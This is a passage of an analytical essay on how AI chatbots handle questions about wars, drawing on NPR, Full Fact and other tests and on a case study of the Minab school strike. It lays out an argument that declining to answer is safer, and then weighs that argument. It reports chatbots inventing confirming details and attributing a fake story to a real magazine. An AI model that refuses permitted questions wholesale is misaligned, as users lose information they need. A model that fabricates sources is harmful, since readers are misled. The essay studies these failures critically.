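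NPR also examined the first page of results from four search engines and compared how often they and the chatbots failed outright to challenge a falsehood. A results page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the false story. This test is lenient, because a user may never open the one link that doesn't repeat the story, but the search engines still failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

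Google replied that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Its point about frequency is fair, because the results show how chatbots handle questions built around propaganda, not what share of all answers about wars are wrong.

### Claims nobody had checked yet

The British charity Full Fact tested chatbots even sooner after false claims appeared. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication.

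Most of the 39 concern British politics and viral pictures, but at least eight are about wars. Grok and a Gemini model labelled a fake image of a funeral for Iranian children as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed that fire in Tel Aviv, and added that an Israeli outlet had posted a matching video on 26 October 2024, showing a burning building on Corkidi Street. These false details made the answer look carefully checked.

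Many answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, often because the models now cited them. Other errors remained. For example, Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a connection for software developers, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles on many of the claims would already have been online, so the retest is weak evidence of how the website would have answered on the first day.

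### Why the results differ

| Test | What the testers asked about | When they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Genome | Seven well-documented matters in the war in Ukraine | Mostly years after the events | Four Western chatbots 86–95% accurate |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Up to about seven months after the stories appeared | About three-quarters debunked |
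| Full Fact | Claims circulating in Britain, many with pictures or video | Just before the charity published its article, and again afterwards | 39 major errors (33 before publication, 6 after), total questions unknown |

The age of the claims probably explains much of the difference. By 2026 the web contained years of reporting and several official investigations on Bucha, while the only material on the fake funeral picture was the posts that spread it. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Questions about a strike are therefore hardest to answer in the first hours after it, when people most want to know.

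Age can't be the whole explanation, because Full Fact also used different models and asked mostly about images. Recognising a street in a video is a different skill from summarising reports about a massacre. The scoring differs too. NPR would have failed an answer that opened with "it depends on one's perspective" and reached the right conclusion five paragraphs later, while Policy Genome seems to have counted some such answers as accurate.

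Another test found a smaller effect of language than Policy Genome did. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about subjects on which Russia spreads propaganda. According to Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, 18% of the answers contained traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to such sources, and the language of the question made only a marginal difference. The institute didn't test Alice, which showed the largest effect of language in Policy Genome's results. The 18% would also include an answer that linked to a Russian state outlet without endorsing its claim.

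The testers knew the correct answer in every case, so none of the three tests measured what a chatbot does when nobody knows the answer. That gap matters for ongoing wars. NPR's questions all rested on false stories, so a chatbot that rejected every accusation as disinformation would have scored almost perfectly, even though it would also have rejected accusations about crimes that really happened. Full Fact found one error of this kind, when a Gemini model dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. NPR's stories also came only from Russia, China and Iran, so its results don't show how chatbots handle falsehoods from Ukraine, Israel or the United States.

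### Declining to answer

The best argument for refusing runs like this:

1. A model that answers questions about recent attacks will sometimes blame the wrong party.
2. A false accusation of that kind can do serious harm, and a chatbot may repeat it to thousands of people.
3. A refusal accuses nobody.
4. A user who meets a refusal can find the answer elsewhere.
5. A model should therefore decline until someone has established the facts.

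Full Fact's list is strong evidence that chatbots make mistakes about recent events, and false accusations clearly do harm in a war. A model that refuses consistently avoids accusing anyone. The one-sided refusals in *Poli-Bias* had a different effect, because when a model analyses an accusation against one country but won't discuss the same accusation against its rival, the first accusation looks more credible.

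The argument for refusing is weakest where it assumes that users will find better information elsewhere. In NPR's test, a person who gave up on a chatbot and read the first page of search results was more likely to find only the false story. AI search summaries as a group, however, failed more often than links. Microsoft therefore probably improved Bing when it stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it, which amounts to a refusal and leaves users with the ordinary links. Whether a refusal helps depends on how reliable the system is compared with whatever people use instead.

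NewsGuard's earlier tests seem to support more caution. By August 2025 the leading chatbots had stopped declining its questions and answered all of them, but they repeated false claims twice as often as a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that "eschewing caution has had a real cost". But a count of false answers leaves out the additional correct ones. Suppose a chatbot used to decline 30 of every 100 questions and now answers them, half correctly. It gives 15 more false answers and 15 more correct ones. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse it is to mislead users than to tell them nothing.

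Refusing to answer does not always endorse the status quo narrative, contrary to OpenAI's claim. On the evening of the al-Ahli explosion, a chatbot that declined to say who was responsible would not have endorsed the dominant story, which was that an Israeli strike had killed 500 people. A permanent refusal is harder to defend. Most strikes never lead to an official finding, so a model that waited for one would usually never answer, which benefits whoever carried out the attack.

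A model can also answer part of a question. It can give the time and place of an explosion, report that the munition is unidentified, and withhold judgment only on who fired it.

### Reporting both sides, and false balance

People who favour reporting both sides argue that users have a right to make up their own minds, and that a fair statement of each nation's case gives them what they need to do so. They also argue that a private company has no authority to decide between two nations.

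Stray (2025) defines this idea precisely in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, using a standard called maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. Stray argues that accuracy alone isn't enough, because someone can deceive people using only true facts.

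This works well for questions about taxes but can fail badly for questions about a war. Suppose one answer states that Russia invaded Ukraine in breach of the UN Charter, and 95% of Ukrainians but 30% of Russians call it fair. A second answer says that both countries share the blame, and 45% of each call it fair. Judged by equal approval, the second answer is better, even though fewer than half of each side approve of it and the evidence supports the first. Stray could reply that people only have to agree that an answer includes their perspective fairly, so a Russian reader might approve of one that described Moscow's case accurately and then rejected it. Some would, but people who are being bombed, or who have heard only their government's account for years, may not call an answer fair if it rejects their side's case.

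The main problem with presenting both sides is that two opposing statements don't give users enough to judge. "Ukraine blames Russia for shelling the monastery, and Russia blames Ukraine" tells a reader what each government claims but leaves out the evidence needed to decide between them. This approach also rewards denial, because if a model treats a fact as open whenever a government disputes it, any government can reopen any fact by issuing a press release.

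Samokhodskyi makes a similar complaint about Grok's answer when asked who provoked the war in Ukraine. Grok called the question "highly contentious" and said the answer "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi accepts that models should stay neutral on subjects such as immigration, but argues that courts and UN investigators have documented Russia's aggression and that when models treat it as a matter of perspective, "they manufacture doubt where evidence is clear".

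That is right about who invaded whom. But "provoked" also concerns causes and motives, and historians can disagree about how much NATO's expansion influenced Moscow while agreeing about who crossed the border. Samokhodskyi goes too far in criticising another chatbot for mentioning NATO's expansion at all alongside Russia's actions. Grok's answer wrongly let the debate about causes cast doubt on the invasion itself. A better answer would first state that Russia invaded and that the Charter forbids it, and then describe the debate about why Russia did so.

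Presenting both sides' claims is most useful when nobody has tested either of them. On the first evening after an explosion, the two governments' statements may be nearly all the information available. A model that reports them with their sources and adds that nobody has checked them doesn't create false balance. The same answer might well do so a year later, because someone may have tested the claims by then.

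### Reporting what named bodies have found

Supporters of this approach argue that commissions, courts and human rights organisations have investigated, while the model hasn't. These bodies publish their methods and standards of proof. A user can look up whether the UN commission found what the model attributes to it, which is much easier than checking the model's own reasoning about a crater. The company also avoids acting as a judge.

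Attribution helps readers check a claim only if it is right. NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its branding. By giving a named source and a date, Meta AI made a fabricated story more believable. Its answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed the figure. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that readers should have to scroll past so much disinformation to find them.

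NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were made up. But a user who sees a row of links may assume the links support everything in the summary.

At their best, chatbots trace a claim to its origin, which is more informative than listing ten outlets that repeat it. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

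A model that reports findings also inherits the faults of the bodies it relies on, including political decisions about which wars get a commission and poor access to one side's territory. The approach still requires some judgement. Someone has to decide whether B'Tselem counts as a named body, whether the Israeli military's own investigation does, and which to mention first. Readers would also give the genocide scholars' resolution on Gaza very different weight depending on whether an answer presented it as the view of "the world's leading genocide scholars" or of "about a quarter of the association's members".

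These difficulties are manageable when a finding exists, because an answer can name the body that made it, the standard of proof and the main objection in two or three sentences. They are worse for an ordinary strike that no one has investigated, because a model that reported only findings would have nothing to report.

### The model's own assessment

A defender of direct answers could argue as follows:

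1. People ask a chatbot about a war because they want an answer, and most won't read five long reports.
2. A model can compare those reports faster, and often more thoroughly, than the user can.
3. An adviser who has compared the evidence should say which way it points.
4. A model should therefore give its own assessment, with its reasons.

The case for a model making its own assessment is strongest on physical facts. A model could say of the al-Ahli hospital explosion that "the published evidence favours a failed Palestinian rocket, but at least one serious investigation disagrees". No single body has issued that assessment in those words, but it is more useful than a list of investigations, and a user can check each step. Even an answer that only reports findings usually needs some judgement like this, at least to decide how much space to give each one.

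The usual objection to a model stating a finding is that its errors can mislead many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different well-informed friend about a strike, and each friend is wrong one time in ten. About 100 people get a wrong answer, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 ask a single model that is wrong one time in twenty, each person is less likely to be misled. But on one question in twenty, they are all misled, and nobody among them has the right answer to correct the others.

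In practice people use several chatbots and also read the news, so the effect is weaker than in the example, but it is still large enough to worry about. Samokhodskyi cites a study of nearly 77,000 people by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which found chatbots remarkably effective at changing political opinions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want control of AI to be "concentrated in the hands of a few", which would be hard to reconcile with a single company giving its verdict on every war.

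A model that withholds its view still influences people through its choice of which findings to report. If it states its assessment openly, users can at least see what they are being asked to believe. This argument for stating a view is persuasive as long as the model gives its reasons and users can test them. It is much less persuasive when the conclusion depends on a judgement that experts disagree about even when they have the same evidence.

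Genocide is the clearest example, as the judges' nine-to-six split over Myanmar's intent showed. A model that gave its own verdict on Gaza would also be inferring intent, but with less evidence and without Israel's confidential defence. It would be more useful to explain what the verdict depends on, such as whether Israel's stated reason for restricting aid accounts for how severe the restrictions were.

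A model may not have a single, consistent assessment. How strongly the models in Chupilkin's test agreed with statements about the war in Ukraine depended on the language of the question. If a company let its model say who was in the right, users in Kyiv and Moscow could get different answers from it, each stated confidently.

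## Whether a model that only reads reports can follow a commission's method

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran investigated the strike, as well as the Iranian government's violence against protesters. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council in September that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses, studied satellite images and video, and examined 75 documents from Iran's government (transcript in UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). A chatbot asked who hit the school reads a few published pages and usually answers within a minute.

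### Which steps a model can take

| What a commission does | Can a model do it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decides which period, parties and bodies of law to cover | Yes | The user's question may mention only one party |
| Lists what it needs to know and where to look | Yes | It can look only at published material |
| Interviews witnesses and protects them | No, it can only report other people's interviews | It can't ask how a witness knows something |
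| Visits the site and examines fragments | No, it can only report what others found there | Often nobody has published the evidence |
| Checks photographs and video | In part | It may place a picture wrongly but confidently |
| Rates each source and each piece of information | Yes, but more crudely | It rarely knows who an anonymous official is |
| Looks for independent corroboration | Yes, if articles name their sources | Many articles don't |
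| Puts the accusation to the accused party | No, it can only report public replies | The party may never have replied |
| Makes a finding under a stated standard of proof | No, it can only report one | Most strikes never get one |
| Publishes its method and corrects its mistakes | In part | Earlier users don't see the correction |

A model's biggest limitation is that it can't interview witnesses. People in Minab disagreed about how many missiles hit the school. Some described a second strike, and the mayor spoke of three in all. An investigator can ask each of them what they saw and what they only heard about, but a model has only the sentences a reporter chose to print. A model also can't protect people who talk to it. Hossain said that fear of reprisals had kept victims and witnesses from coming forward. A chatbot that invited people in Iran to describe what they had seen would be collecting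 statements that could endanger them, without a commission's safeguards.

The mission and a model differ less in their access to the site, because Iran did not let the mission into the country. Hossain warned that the mission's findings captured only part of the violations.

Models now try to check images, with mixed results. When Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of excavators digging graves for the victims in Minab, AI models linked it to other disasters, but fact-checkers later confirmed that it was genuine. Grok and a Gemini model had made the opposite mistake with the fake funeral picture. An investigator who can't establish where a picture comes from can leave it out, and a model could likewise tell the user that it doesn't know.

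Models are better suited to tracing a claim to its origin. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) is a Reuters report on an Israeli site. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* is an Associated Press report in a Dubai newspaper. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reprints a text from UN News. A model can identify these origins from the bylines in seconds. All three articles describe one UN report, so their agreement is good evidence of what the mission concluded but doesn't add evidence that the mission was right.

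However, a model can't become an investigator by reading more articles. Most of what it reads about a strike is secondary, and Ali and colleagues found that missions can't base a finding on secondary sources alone.

The accused party is also more likely to answer a UN body than a chatbot, though sometimes it doesn't answer the UN either. The newsletter writer Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

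Ali and colleagues list independence and impartiality among the principles that UN missions must follow. The companies that make models may have their own interests. The US military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If a user asks Claude about Minab, it can at least disclose that connection.

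A model with web search can find a correction on the day it appears, but someone who got the earlier answer won't hear about it, so answers should be dated. For example, four days after the strike, the UN mission said that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls (The Kathmandu Post, 2026). But both boys and girls attended the school, and later lists of the dead include 73 boys and 47 girls.

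### Whether a model should use a commission's wording

The case for copying the way commissions word their findings goes like this:

1. Commissions, like models, have to describe events before all the evidence is available.
2. They vary their wording with the strength of the evidence, which tells readers how firm each claim is.
3. People who ask a model about a war need to know that too.
4. A model should therefore word its answers as commissions do.

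When a commission calls something unclear, it has usually looked for witnesses and documents and not found enough. A model may call something unclear because nobody knows, because it missed the right page, or because it misread the page it found. "No one has established who fired the missile" and "I found no report of who fired the missile" are different claims, and a model should make the first only if it has a source for it.

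An experiment suggests that this choice of words affects readers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People may respond to news about a war differently than to medical advice, but the result is a reason for a model to express its own uncertainty in the first person.

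Graded wording also probably doesn't tell readers how firm a claim is. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood phrases from the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. People took such phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numbers beside the words helped.

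The phrases commissions use to express certainty have no agreed numerical probabilities, and journalists already make them sound more or less certain than they are. The mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes. Ynetnews wrote in its headline that the strikes "were war crimes", while Gulf News called them "possible" war crimes. A reader who saw only the headlines might think that two bodies had disagreed.

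The most serious objection to the argument is that a commission's wording implies that someone has done the work of a commission. Suppose a model writes, "There are reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school." A reader would assume that someone had weighed testimony and applied a standard of proof. If the model has only read the news, nobody has done so, and the sentence is misleading even if the United States did strike the school. "Verified", "confirmed" and "corroborated" create the same problem, because each implies that someone has checked the claim.

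A model can avoid suggesting that it investigated the events itself by naming the body and its standard. Writing "The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school" adds only a few words, and a reader can check it. The model can still use "probably" or "appears" for its own reading of the evidence, because those words don't suggest an investigation. A short explanation, such as "a lower standard than a criminal court's", would help readers who don't know the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe".

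This solution depends on models naming their sources correctly, which they often fail to do. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. The four assistants tested have since changed, so the current rate may be different.

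### The school in Minab

Suppose someone asks, "Who hit the school, and was it a war crime?" The answer depends heavily on the date.

Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel within hours. On 1 March US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, said it was looking into reports of civilian harm. On 4 March the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the United States "would not deliberately target a school". News organisations had by then checked that videos of the ruined building were genuine. On that day a model could have answered:

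> A strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February, while the United States and Israel were bombing targets across Iran. Iranian authorities say about 150 people died, most of them children, and blame those two countries. The US says it is investigating and would not deliberately target a school. The timing points to a US or Israeli strike, but I found no published evidence that identifies the weapon, and a stray Iranian missile is possible. If the attackers knew this was a school with no military use, the strike was a war crime. If they mistook it for part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, the main legal question is how carefully they had checked.

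The stray missile deserves its clause because at al-Ahli the explanation that seemed obvious on the first evening turned out to be doubtful.

This answer was out of date within a day. On 5 March Reuters reported that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Two days later Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful and asked for a war crimes investigation. It noted that neither the US nor Israel had claimed the strike, and that an Israeli military spokesperson was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. The same day, President Trump said that Iran was responsible and that its munitions were inaccurate. On 11 March the New York Times reported the military inquiry's preliminary finding that the US was responsible. Officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to Middle East Eye's summary.

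Reuters and the New York Times both relied on people who knew about the same Pentagon inquiry, so their reports together are worth little more than one source. That source was still a good one, because the officials were speaking against their own side's interests. By mid-March, a model that presented Trump's claim and Iran's as equally supported would have created a false balance. Trump's account also changed. In June, he said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school and cited an investigation, according to Ynetnews. A model that still quoted the March claim as the American position would misinform its users.

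The Pentagon's report could show what the planners knew, but the Pentagon has not published it. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings the same month, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) credits that news to Bloomberg and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. By 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still released nothing,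 according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces had fired Tomahawk missiles at the school. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the compound next door. It found no evidence of military use. According to Ynetnews, the mission said the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not checked it properly. The mission said this went beyond negligence because US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

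The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility, and pointed out that the US had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. On 5 December 2026 a model could answer the same question like this:

> The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe so, a lower standard than a criminal court's. US military investigators had reached a similar preliminary view by March, according to press reports. The US government has not accepted responsibility or published its own investigation, and it rejects the UN's report. The mission also concluded that the strike was a war crime, because US forces attacked recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian. It did not accuse them of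 deliberately attacking children. No court has ruled, and much depends on what the planners knew. An Iranian prosecutor put the dead at 156, including 120 children.

The model's own assessment, "almost certainly", is stronger than the mission's standard of proof, but the evidence justifies it. According to Shalev, the US is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks, and the head of Central Command conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A newsletter is a weak source for that remark, but an Associated Press investigation also concluded that at least one US missile had hit the school. Forensic Architecture and Sky News also blamed the US after studying videos, satellite images and survivors' accounts for more than four months.

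The war crime is less certain than the responsibility, although the mission used the same standard of proof for both. A model can easily distort the war crime finding when shortening it. The mission accused US forces of aiming at the school building without properly checking whether it was still a military target, but "the school was the intended point of impact" sounds like an accusation that the US set out to kill schoolchildren. By contrast, the mission called Israel's 2025 air strike on Evin prison in Tehran the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A model that summarised both as "the UN found a war crime" would lose the difference between intention and recklessness.

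That difference could decide the outcome of a trial. The Rome Statute usually requires intent and knowledge, and it has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. But judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases about attacks on civilians. The strike may therefore be a war crime under one body of law and harder to prosecute under another, even if every fact in the mission's report is correct.

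The death toll is still slightly uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and the Associated Press says there is no final count. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes, including 22 deaths in the town of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's figure, so the two figures may not be independent.

A model should be less firm about Lamerd than about Minab. In the same report, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible for both strikes, but the evidence outside the report is much stronger for Minab. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike, and no American investigators seem to have told reporters otherwise.

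The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters. Iran dismisses the mission too. Its *Clarification Note* on two earlier reports accused the mission of arranging claims to suit "Pre-Ordered Conclusions". A model that treats the mission as an authority on Minab should also treat it as one on the protests, and mention each government's rejection in similar terms.

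### What careful wording costs

The December answer is more than 120 words long, and many people would prefer the five-word "The US did, by mistake." That version states the American account of the planners' state of mind as fact and leaves out the UN's accusation. "The US did, and the UN calls it a war crime" is almost as short and much fairer, though it omits the standard of proof and the American rejection of the accusation. It would be a reasonable choice for someone who wants one sentence, as long as the model gives the rest when asked.

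A long, careful answer about a strike takes more time to read, and it could also seem more reliable than a short one simply because it is long. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence.

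Both problems are smaller if the model answers first and hedges only what is in doubt. In the March answer, the date and place are unqualified because nobody disputed them, while the death toll is explicitly attributed to the Iranian authorities. If a model wrote "reportedly" in every sentence, readers could not tell that the toll was less certain than the date. Details about Tomahawks, coordinates and the Rome Statute can wait for a follow-up question.

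### When nobody has investigated

A model can name the body that made a finding only if some body has made one. According to Amnesty International, air strikes in March 2026 damaged police stations and homes in the Niloufar and Javadieh areas of Tehran and killed at least 25 civilians. Amnesty also examined a third attack, which killed 16. The US and Israel had announced strikes on "regime" targets in the city, but neither confirmed these three. A model could report that one of the two countries was probably responsible but that it can't tell which. Its account of the law would also have to be conditional. Police are normally civilians, but Iran's police belong to the wider armed forces, so a police station there may be a military objective. If these stations were, the question would be whether the expected harm to the neighbours was excessive.

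Most strikes don't even get an Amnesty report. Additional Protocol I created a permanent body for such cases, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. But it can open an inquiry only if the states involved consent, and publishes its findings only if all the parties agree. In 2020 Ali and colleagues found no public reports from the commission to examine.

A model can still sort the evidence as a commission would, without making a finding. Suppose a strike hit a clinic last night. The model might write, "Two local news sites report that a strike hit the clinic and killed nine people. Both quote the health ministry. I found no pictures, no claim of responsibility and no investigation." The reader can then see that both reports rely on one source, and what kind of evidence would change the answer. If a picture of a missile fragment appears in the morning, the model can add what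 the picture shows and who identified the fragment.

A model that finds no pictures of an event may have searched in the wrong language, or the pictures may not have reached the web. Hossain told the Human Rights Council that Iran's restrictions on communications had made the mission's work harder, and they would hinder a model that depends on what people post online even more. A model that finds little should therefore tell users so, without implying that little happened.
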